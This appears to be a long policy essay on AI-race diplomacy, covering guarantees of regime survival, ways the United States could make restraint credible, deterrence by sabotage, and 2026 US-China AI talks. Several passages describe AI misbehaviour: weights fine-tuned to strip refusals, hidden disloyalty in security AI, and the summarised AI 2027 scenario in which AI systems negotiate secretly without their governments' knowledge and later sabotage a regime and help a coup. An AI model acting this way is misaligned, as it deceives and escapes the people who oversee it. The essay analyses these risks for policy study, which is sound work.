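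The ruler also has to have strong confidence in the guarantee. Suppose he thinks his risk will be 3 percent if the promise is good and 5 percent if it is worthless. With private benefits of 115 a year, he should sign only if he is about 95 percent sure the promise is good. After Libya and the Iran deal, few rulers would be that sure of an American promise. If the settlement gave him 125 a year instead, he would need to be only 54 percent sure. Because a modest increase in benefits can offset so much doubt, those who want to protect rulers should also want to pay them well.

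### When fear of the race is enough

A ruler has reasons to fear an AI race even if he expects to do well for a while. A rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on everyone else and keep doing so. Amodei thinks this is possible because each generation of AI can help design the next, which could let the leader keep pulling ahead. The ruler's own generals might also get control of the most capable systems, or the systems might escape human control.

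If these fears are strong enough, nobody has to promise a dictator anything. Iran's leaders signed the 2015 deal without a promise about their survival, because they expected relief from sanctions that were hurting them. Amodei's exception for biological weapons is similar, since an epidemic would threaten an autocrat as well as his enemies. Someone who takes this view would try to show rulers how dangerous the race is to them, which takes fewer resources than protecting them and is easier to defend in public.

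The difficulty is that a ruler might win the race. A removal risk of 4 percent may be his rough average of the risks he would face after winning and after losing. Suppose victory would cut his risk to 1 percent, making office worth 1,681, and defeat would raise it to 10 percent, making it worth 690. If he thinks he has an even chance of winning, he prefers racing to a settlement without a guarantee. Two rivals in a close contest could both think their chances are that good, especially if their advisers are afraid to bring them bad news. With a guarantee that holds his risk at 3 percent, he would race only if he put his chances above 78 percent.

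Fear of losing has another drawback as a basis for agreement, which is that it works best on the ruler who is behind and gives the one who is ahead less reason to settle. Fear of AI itself could give both a reason to settle, because a system that nobody controls would threaten the winner too. Whether fear of the race is enough therefore depends largely on which danger rulers believe in. If they mainly fear each other, a guarantee of survival would still help secure an agreement.

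### The objection to protecting autocrats

A regime-survival guarantee would harm the ruler's subjects, who would not be at the talks. Amodei makes a similar point about China, where he thinks ordinary people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression and have no say in what their government does. The Cuban and Syrian bargains had such victims too, but AI may add the possibility that the repression never ends.

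Amodei thinks so because autocrats have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, whereas an AI system need not. He describes systems that read billions of conversations to identify everyone who disagrees with the government, and drones that follow individual citizens. A regime with a 5 percent chance of falling each year has about an 8 percent chance of lasting fifty years. If surveillance cut the yearly chance of falling to half a percent, the chance of lasting fifty years would rise to 78 percent. *Better Futures*, a collection of essays by Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, discusses how such outcomes could become locked in. It lists preventing autocracy after human-level AI arrives as one way to keep humanity's options open.

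Negotiators might be tempted to restrict military AI but let a ruler keep AI surveillance systems that protect him from removal. If those systems cut his removal risk to 1 percent and his private benefits were 115 a year, office would be worth about 1,933 to him, far more than with the guarantee in the table. Foreign governments could make this concession simply by leaving domestic policing out of the text. It might be the easiest way for them to win his consent, but also the most harmful to his people.

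Promising survival to rulers who build dangerous AI may also give others a reason to start building it, or at least to look as if they might. Amodei points out that some undemocratic countries already have large data centres, often as part of projects by companies from democracies, and that their governments could seize them. A protected ruler might also be more likely to cheat, since he would have less to fear from foreigners and his own citizens if he were caught.

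Defenders of a guarantee can reply that leaving a ruler alone is different from helping him stay in power. The United States promised not to invade Cuba and then kept an embargo on the island for six decades. A settlement could likewise rule out overthrow by force while banning the worst surveillance tools, or the guarantor could at least refuse to supply them. But a ruler values this kind of promise less. If it only cut his risk of removal from 5 percent to 4, office would be worth about 1,307, and he would still refuse unless he also feared the race. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find out what a secret police force does with them.

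A more uncomfortable reply is that refusing to settle might not free anyone, because autocrats can also build surveillance systems during a race. Amodei himself describes a world in which several powers balance one another and each represses its own people, who could not easily rebel without powerful AI of their own. His remedy is for democracies to get far enough ahead to contain the autocracies. This requires winning the race, so people who adopt his remedy accept the risks of racing on behalf of everyone else, including the autocrats' subjects.

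Much of the disagreement, then, is about how dangerous the race is and how permanent the repression would be. A time limit, which Forethought's collection covers in a section on explicitly temporary commitments, would help a little. If the promise not to overthrow a government lasted ten years, later leaders would at least have to decide whether to renew it. But the surveillance systems built in those ten years would still exist after the promise expired.

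The moral objection seems very strong against any settlement that wins a ruler's consent by tolerating AI repression. It is much weaker against a promise not to invade a nuclear power. No foreign army was going to free the ruler's subjects anyway, so keeping that promise takes almost nothing from them.

### Presidents and chief executives

Elected leaders also have private stakes in AI. A president who loses office usually keeps his freedom and his pension, so he needs less protection than an autocrat. But he could lose an election if a limit on AI slowed the economy beforehand, and the dangers the limit prevented might not have appeared until after he left office. He may also want to keep the technology for himself. Amodei warns that because AI tools need very few people to operate them, even a democratic government could use them to get around the safeguards that stop its army and intelligence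 services from turning on its citizens.

Amodei ranks AI companies below China, the democracies that compete in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres among the actors he worries about. He admits this is awkward for a chief executive to say. The companies run huge data centres, know most about how to use the best models, and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people. A strict settlement would reduce what they could build and sell.

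The head of a company can't refuse a treaty as a ruler can, because his government can make the terms law. But he can lobby against it, or for terms that hurt his competitors, and he has good access to the negotiators. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Tim Cook of Apple were all expected at the White House dinner for Xi that September. Amodei has an interest too, since denying chips to China while America builds quickly would help Anthropic as well as, in his view, democracy. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but readers should weigh it as they would an argument from Nvidia for selling the chips.

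Companies are easier to compensate than rulers because investors lose mainly money under a settlement, which a government can replace. An executive who wants to be the one who builds the most powerful technology in history would be harder to satisfy.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Governments have so far agreed on much less than a settlement. President Trump and President Xi talked about AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but, as Stan noted, signed nothing. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Before Xi's state visit that month, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but saw an opening for cooperation on AI's most dangerous risks.

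The visit, from 23 to 25 September, produced eight published outcomes, listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). In the one on AI, the two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

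The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not a specific definition of it. On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that they still differed over international rules. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails but quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

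Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave the most specific description a day later. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He also said that competition would not affect this agreement and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

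Neither the September list nor the Chinese account of the November meeting contains a promise about the survival of either government. The September list commits both sides to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", which is much weaker than a pledge of non-interference. In Shenzhen, Trump also said that the United States does not support independence for Taiwan. That may matter to Xi personally, since losing the island for good would badly damage his party's standing at home, but neither account ties the statement to AI.

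Xi may still want such a promise, and a settlement may still need one. A dialogue and an incident channel expose neither president to new danger, and keeping humans involved in military decisions may even strengthen a ruler's hold on his own forces. Rulers would have more reason to ask for protection if the talks turned to inspecting data centres or limiting the AI that their security services can use.

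## Whether a promise to spare a rival government could be believed in an age of powerful AI

Suppose Washington promised never to use AI to overthrow the Chinese government. Qaddafi's protection failed after he gave up his weapons programme. China would keep its weapons, but American power might grow so much that they no longer protected it. In the guarantor's condition, G ≤ C + R, a large enough lead in AI could reduce both C, the cost of removing a ruler, and R, the penalty for breaking a promise to him.

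In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. They use "trampling" to mean exploiting a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They doubt that AI will necessarily give anyone such an advantage, since its holder would have to be nearly immune to nuclear retaliation. But a rival that feared the United States would gain one might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. In their view, the United States would make the promise for its own benefit, to avoid such an attack.

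The promise would have to come from the government, although private companies build the systems. The Defense Department already buys AI from several of these companies, and foreign governments may assume that the companies and the government have closer ties than they do. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

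### Why today's incentives may not last

A penalty that deters the United States today may not deter it once it has a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Other governments could not punish it by refusing later bargains if it no longer needed them. If AI made the country vastly richer, a fine that looks enormous now would look small. With C close to zero, the guarantor's condition becomes G ≤ R, so the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be at least as large as everything the United States could gain by trampling a rival.

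The type shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. Voters replace presidents, and presidents change their minds, but in bargaining models a government is usually either aggressive or restrained and stays that way. A rival may also expect the prospect of dominance to make any government more aggressive. Nobody in office has held that much power before, so past restraint under ordinary conditions is weak evidence of how they would use it.

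Patell and Guest show how little doubt it takes to undo the promise. Let c be what a preventive war would cost the rival, V the larger loss it would suffer if trampled, and p the chance that a restrained America turns aggressive by the time it has the advantage. The rival compares a certain loss of c with an expected loss of p·V, so it holds back only if

p ≤ c / V.

If a rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from being trampled, it holds back from attacking as long as the chance of being trampled is no more than 20 percent. Suppose each new president brings an 8 percent chance of a lasting turn to aggression. The total chance is about 15 percent after two changes of president and 22 percent after three. A rival that expected the other state's advantage to arrive only after the third change would have reason to attack, even if it fully trusted the president who made the promise.

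### Why spending money proves so little

A government can try to prove its intentions with a costly signal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a statement or action that would bring political, reputational or monetary losses if the government backed down. Patell and Guest use a broader classification by the political scientist Kai Quek, which has four types and includes losses that a government suffers whether or not it backs down.

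| Signal | When the government pays | What it saves by keeping its promise | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | The whole cost | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Nothing | Money spent on making AI systems obey their rules |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Nothing | Continuing to pay for that work every year |
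| Reducible costs | At the start | Some or all of what it paid | Assets that a third party holds and later returns |

Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive government has more reason to bear them than a restrained one. Suppose the United States would lose 20 in a preventive war and, if its government were aggressive, would gain 50 by trampling its rival. A restrained government would accept sunk costs of up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 70, because peace would spare it the war and give it time to gain the advantage. The aggressive government would accept any cost the restrained one would, so the rival cannot tell from the cost which kind of government it faces. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

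Tying hands can work without revealing anyone's intentions. If the penalty for breaking the promise is greater than 50, even the aggressive government keeps it, and the rival doesn't need to know which kind it faces. Such a penalty is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the voters benefit. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because ruling as a tyrant is less attractive than leading a prosperous world, but that it probably wouldn't be enough by itself.

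With reducible costs, the government loses something it owns if it tramples, so the loss doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval. But the loss would still have to exceed the gains from trampling. Patell and Guest therefore also consider foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make trampling impossible or nearly so instead of only imposing a loss for it.

### Writing the promise into AI systems

A model specification is a document that sets out how a developer wants its AI system to behave. The United States could require these documents to include respect for other countries' sovereignty, and developers could train their systems to follow them. If this worked perfectly, the systems would refuse orders to design a weapon for a first strike or to run an influence campaign against a foreign government. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, writes in *Crucial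 Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the specification could forbid AI systems from helping the United States overthrow foreign governments.

Users still get AI systems to do things their developers forbade, and someone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply train a refusal away. The rival would therefore need to know that every powerful American system had the restriction, that nobody had removed it, and that no secret data centre was running a system without it. Showing this could expose how American companies build their models. A system that refuses to plan an attack might still help with ordinary research that others later use to build weapons. Forbidding all such research would give up much of the value of powerful AI.

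AI systems also help build their successors, so a restriction would have to pass from one generation to the next. If each generation had a 95 percent chance of keeping it, the chance that it survived ten generations would be about 60 percent. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to refuse to help create a successor without the restriction. This is technically very difficult, and it would weaken people's ability to correct a system that turned out to have bad goals. Someone could also use the same method to make worse instructions permanent.

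A government may also resist limits on its own AI. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* discusses a dispute in which the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and a judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The wider argument is partly about what contracts permitting "any lawful use" allow and who decides. A department that wants to use AI for anything the law permits will probably not welcome a model that refuses its orders for the sake of a foreign government.

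### Chips that enforce rules

Limits built into hardware would be harder to remove than limits trained into a model. Onni Aarne and James Petrie propose adding a separate processor to each advanced AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. This processor could report what the chip was doing or block forbidden computations. Their 2025 paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explains that rival governments could agree on rules for the chips to enforce, and that no government could change the rules alone. A country could still leave the agreement by making unrestricted chips, but the others would have time to react.

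The rival governments would first have to trust the chip. Either could worry that the other had hidden a backdoor in the design, so Aarne and Petrie suggest designing it together and justifying every choice. If they can't cooperate that closely, each side could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave different results. International inspectors would watch the factories and examine a random sample of finished chips.

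If inspectors sampled one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one chip from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, but only about a 10 percent chance with a batch of 100. This sampling rate might be good enough against a government trying to train a powerful model in secret, because that takes a great many chips. It is much weaker against theft, because a thief might need only one compromised chip to copy a model and run it elsewhere.

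Hardware limits are hard to apply to research for the same reason as limits in a specification. The chips could block a computation known to be dangerous, but it is hard to write a rule against a weapon that nobody has imagined yet. Patell and Guest also cite a 2025 estimate by Petrie and colleagues that the hardware might take several years to develop. A government that expects to fall decisively behind before then would need some other protection.

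### Collateral and automatic punishment

Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would give a third party something valuable, which it would forfeit if it broke its promise. Money would be poor collateral. If the third party returns it after ten years, an aggressive government can wait ten years and then attack. Its value may also fall relative to what is at stake. Assets worth 5 percent of today's American economy would be worth 0.05 percent of an economy a hundred times larger. Patell and Guest suggest, very tentatively, using things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

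Computing power looks more promising as collateral. The United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, so it would never need them back. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States might try to capture the chips at the same time, but attacking two places at once is harder than attacking one. The collateral would matter less if American companies kept building data centres at home, so the rival would care about the share of American computing power held abroad as well as the amount.

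Automatic degradation would do the damage without needing a host. If sensors detected an American first strike, a device might cut the power to important military data centres or lock certain weapons. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a roughly similar rule for restoring UN sanctions.

The United States would have to accept the danger that a rival could shut down American defences by faking the signs of an American attack. A manual override would reduce that danger, but a president who meant to attack could use it too. Both sides would need more confidence in the sensors if the penalty were harsher. Washington could also build new systems outside the arrangement, as it could with restricted models, though replacing the old ones would take time and money.

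### Weapons that cannot strike first

Eric Drexler proposed in 1986 that technology might make weapons that work only for defence, which he called active shields. Unlike an ordinary missile, which can start a war or answer an attack, an active shield would have sensors and a decision system that kept it locked until it detected an attack. If active shields made up most of the American arsenal, and none of its other weapons were adequate for conquest, the United States could defend itself but would struggle to overpower another country. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised people from using them, although these don't restrict the government that owns them.

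Defining an attack would be a serious problem. A shield's owner might feed it false evidence in order to strike first, while an enemy might jam its sensors to keep it locked during a real attack. Each side would also have reason to negotiate for criteria it secretly knew how to fool. Narrower rules might be easier to trust. Patell and Guest give the example of a missile that disables itself when it crosses into an adversary's airspace, which requires detecting only the missile's location, not determining who started the war.

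But a missile that can never enter enemy airspace can't be used to threaten retaliation. Washington would want to keep enough other weapons to deter a nuclear attack, and its rival would wonder whether those were also enough for a first strike. Active shields would reassure a rival most if defence were so effective that neither side needed to threaten retaliation, which is far from the present balance.

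### Congress and secret programmes

Changes to American law would need no new technology. Weapons that come out of AI research would probably fall under special access programmes, the Pentagon's most secret category. For some of these programmes, the defence secretary can limit reports to a handful of members and staff on the relevant congressional committees. Patell and Guest suggest removing that power for weapons derived from AI, and promising to use such weapons only in response to aggression.

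Congress could also require the president to consult it before using force, but the wording of the law would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Presidents have also read existing limits narrowly. Obama's lawyers argued that the air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities".

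Covert action is closer to what a ruler fears, and Congress has less control over it. The president normally has to notify the intelligence committees before an operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances he can limit notice to eight senior members. He can also delay notice, as long as he reports "in a timely fashion", a phrase the law does not define. Patell and Guest would replace that phrase with a fixed period and inform more committees. This would make a secret plan to overthrow a government more likely to meet objections in Washington, but it might not stop a plan that Congress supported.

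These changes would raise R a little, or at least slow a president down. They could also alarm the rival they were meant to reassure, because it might infer from a sudden rule about AI weapons that the United States expects to have some. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk. They also recommend regular diplomacy and appointing officials with a record of respecting sovereignty, but they accept that private assurances are easy to give and that officials change.

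### How much reassurance would be enough

Patell and Guest conclude that if a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and wants to trample the rival, Washington would find it very hard to make its restraint believable. A combination of many measures and some technical breakthroughs might be enough. They also think Washington is very unlikely to accept escrow, active shields or automatic degradation today, and they are not sure it should accept them.

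They are more hopeful about an uncertain rival, which may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to trample others. In the earlier example, a rival held back if it put the chance of being trampled at no more than 20 percent. If it is certain that America will get the advantage, the promise has to persuade it that the chance of misuse is no more than 20 percent. If it sees a 70 percent chance that the advantage is possible and a 70 percent chance that America would then get it, it will hold back even if it puts the chance of misuse at 40 percent. A rival that expects to catch up also needs the promise to hold for only a few years.

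This is a good argument for modest measures now, when nobody knows how far AI will shift the balance. But it weakens as the United States nears an advantage, because the rival would doubt American power less and fear it more. Washington also may not learn that its reassurance was too weak until the rival attacks. For a promise to last through that period, the stronger measures would have to be in place before they seemed necessary.

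### The dangers a foreign promise leaves out

Patell and Guest focus on the survival of countries, but a ruler also has to worry about threats from his people, his officials and, increasingly, his own AI systems. China's leaders could lose power while the country kept its borders, army and independence, even if a promise to protect the country held perfectly.

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, illustrates this in one of its two endings. In the story, the American and Chinese governments race to build superintelligent AI. American diplomats warn their Chinese counterparts that China's system is secretly disloyal and offer to prove it if China gives them access. The Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. Their system then negotiates without their knowledge with the American one, which tells the White House everything.

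The two systems present a peace treaty that gives each government nearly everything it wants. To enforce it, they design a new AI that puts the treaty above any later order, and chips that can run only that AI. Each country gradually replaces its old chips with the new ones. Once most of the chips in use run the new AI, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war against its own machines. This is the strongest kind of foreclosure guarantee, and the two countries stay at peace.

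In *AI 2027*, the treaty does not save the Chinese government. Around 2030, large protests for democracy break out, and the government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. Drones help carry out a bloodless coup, and elections follow. The AI systems in both countries had planned this for years. *AI 2027* describes itself as a forecast, not a recommendation. Its events are invented, so they are no evidence that a real treaty would end this way, but they show how countries could keep a promise to each other while one of the rulers who signed it fell.

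An autocrat who relies on AI instead of officers may be safer from ordinary plots but more exposed to hidden disloyalty in the AI. Suppose he has twenty commanders, each with a 10 percent chance of betraying him, and a coup needs eleven of them. If they decide independently, his chance of falling is less than one in a million, though real commanders conspire, so the true risk is far higher. If he replaces them with copies of a single AI system that has a 2 percent chance of hidden disloyalty, his chance of falling is 2 percent, because all the copies would betray him together.

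A foreign power could promise not to tamper with those systems. The ruler would find it very hard to check whether it had kept that promise, since he could not easily tell foreign sabotage from a fault in training or the work of his own engineers. Inspections might help, but they would show foreigners how his security services operate. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman, a commentator on AI, writes that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to manage social stability, and technological self-reliance as essential to the regime's security. If that is right, the Party will be reluctant to let foreigners inspect the systems it most wants to protect from them.

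### Whether the promise should hold during a massacre

As Libya showed, a promise that lapses when a ruler starts killing his people is worth little to him. The guarantor would decide when the exception applied, and could interpret it in its own favor. An AI system with an absolute rule against overthrowing foreign governments would remove that discretion, but it would also refuse to help stop a genocide if that meant removing the government responsible.

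The case for an unconditional promise is that it might prevent a war between nuclear powers. Suppose such a war would kill 100 million people, and an unconditional promise makes it one percentage point less likely than a promise with an exception for massacres. The unconditional promise then saves a million lives on average. Only very large massacres that intervention could have stopped would outweigh that. On this view, people who insist on an exception ask the rest of the world to bear a risk of war to keep an option they would seldom use well.

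The argument against an unconditional promise gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful. Promising not to invade China gives up almost nothing today, but with a decisive strategic advantage, the United States might be able to stop a massacre there at little risk. Keeping the promise would then deny victims help they could have received, and a ruler with AI surveillance might leave them no way to help themselves. Even the one-percentage-point gain is doubtful. If American leaders would break the promise once the killing began, the ruler has reason to disbelieve it, and making it unconditional gains nothing unless something other than their goodwill enforces it.

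The guarantor could rule out a narrower set of actions, such as a first strike or an AI-run campaign to bring down the government, and remain free to impose sanctions, shelter refugees and publish evidence of crimes. A democracy could plausibly keep that promise in public, but it would leave victims with much less help than a rescue would. Letting the Security Council decide on exceptions would not help people in China, since China has a veto. An unconditional promise seems defensible if the danger of war is high and nothing weaker would reduce it. If the rival would hold back anyway, such a promise is very hard to justify to the people abandoned under it.

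### Keeping the power to retaliate

A government that can't believe a promise may prefer to prevent its rival from ever gaining the advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an arrangement in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage might begin with cyberattacks and escalate to strikes on power plants or data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects of this kind are relatively easy to sabotage, and that MAIM already roughly describes the current situation. They propose making the arrangement more stable without asking any government to trust another.

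In the guarantor's condition, sabotage prevents C from falling. That protection is closer to what Castro had before 1991 than to anything Qaddafi had.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives each a probability: 70 percent that China would expect a superintelligent America to disempower it, 60 percent that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and 60 percent that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three are true. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show where the strategy could fail.

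China might not recognise the moment to act, because AI improves gradually, with no single event like a missile launch. The United States could add computing power in small steps or move its projects underground. China might also fear that bombing an American data centre would start a nuclear war. Delaney answers some of these objections himself, arguing that deterrence can work without a precise red line and that China could start with minor sabotage that left time to negotiate. Without that time, the attempt to keep a balance could cause the war it was supposed to prevent.

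Aarne and Petrie suggest a less violent way to keep a balance than bombing. Each bloc's chips could need a regular licence to operate, which the other bloc could withhold. A government that was falling behind could threaten to switch off much of its rival's computing power unless the rival slowed down or shared its technology. They also consider caps on the computing power that goes into a model, and a joint international project to develop the most advanced AI.

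*AI 2040*, a later plan from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, combines this veto with data centres abroad. Unlike *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation, and it would delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States would build new data centres in Mongolia, within reach of China's forces, and China would build its own in Canada, within reach of American forces. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular messages from the other. The group puts the chance of this plan or something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo by 80,000 Hours.

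Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* questions whether either government would punish the other for cheating. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return and fall further behind. By 2040 the plan would give the United States about twice as much computing power as China. If the two countries destroyed everything the deal exposed, the United States would have about ten times as much as China left in reserve. China might therefore choose to race instead of retaliating, and an American government that foresaw this would have less reason to fear being punished for cheating.

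Speed is the other problem. The plan lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033, which by the plan's estimate would make a runaway burst of AI progress 25 times faster. A burst that would have taken a year would take about two weeks, and a government that spent several days confirming a violation might act too late. Forethought suggests letting very reliable AI systems launch the attack without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would require a ruler who already worries about his AI's loyalty to give it control of a military strike.

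A ban on building superintelligence would avoid the need for promises or threats about how to use it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban led by the United States and China that would limit the computing power used in training and track AI chips internationally. Governments would still have to punish cheating, but they could do so before anyone had an overwhelming lead.

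Aarne and Petrie expect the leading country to offer a promise about sovereignty, because it can make that promise and keep its lead, but they expect the weaker country to prefer a balance of power. If the weaker country accepts the promise and lets the leader go ahead, someone may invent a weapon years later that the promise did not mention, and by then the weaker country can no longer insist on new terms. A government that doubts it could rely on American restraint should therefore bargain for a balance early, while it can still threaten to refuse.
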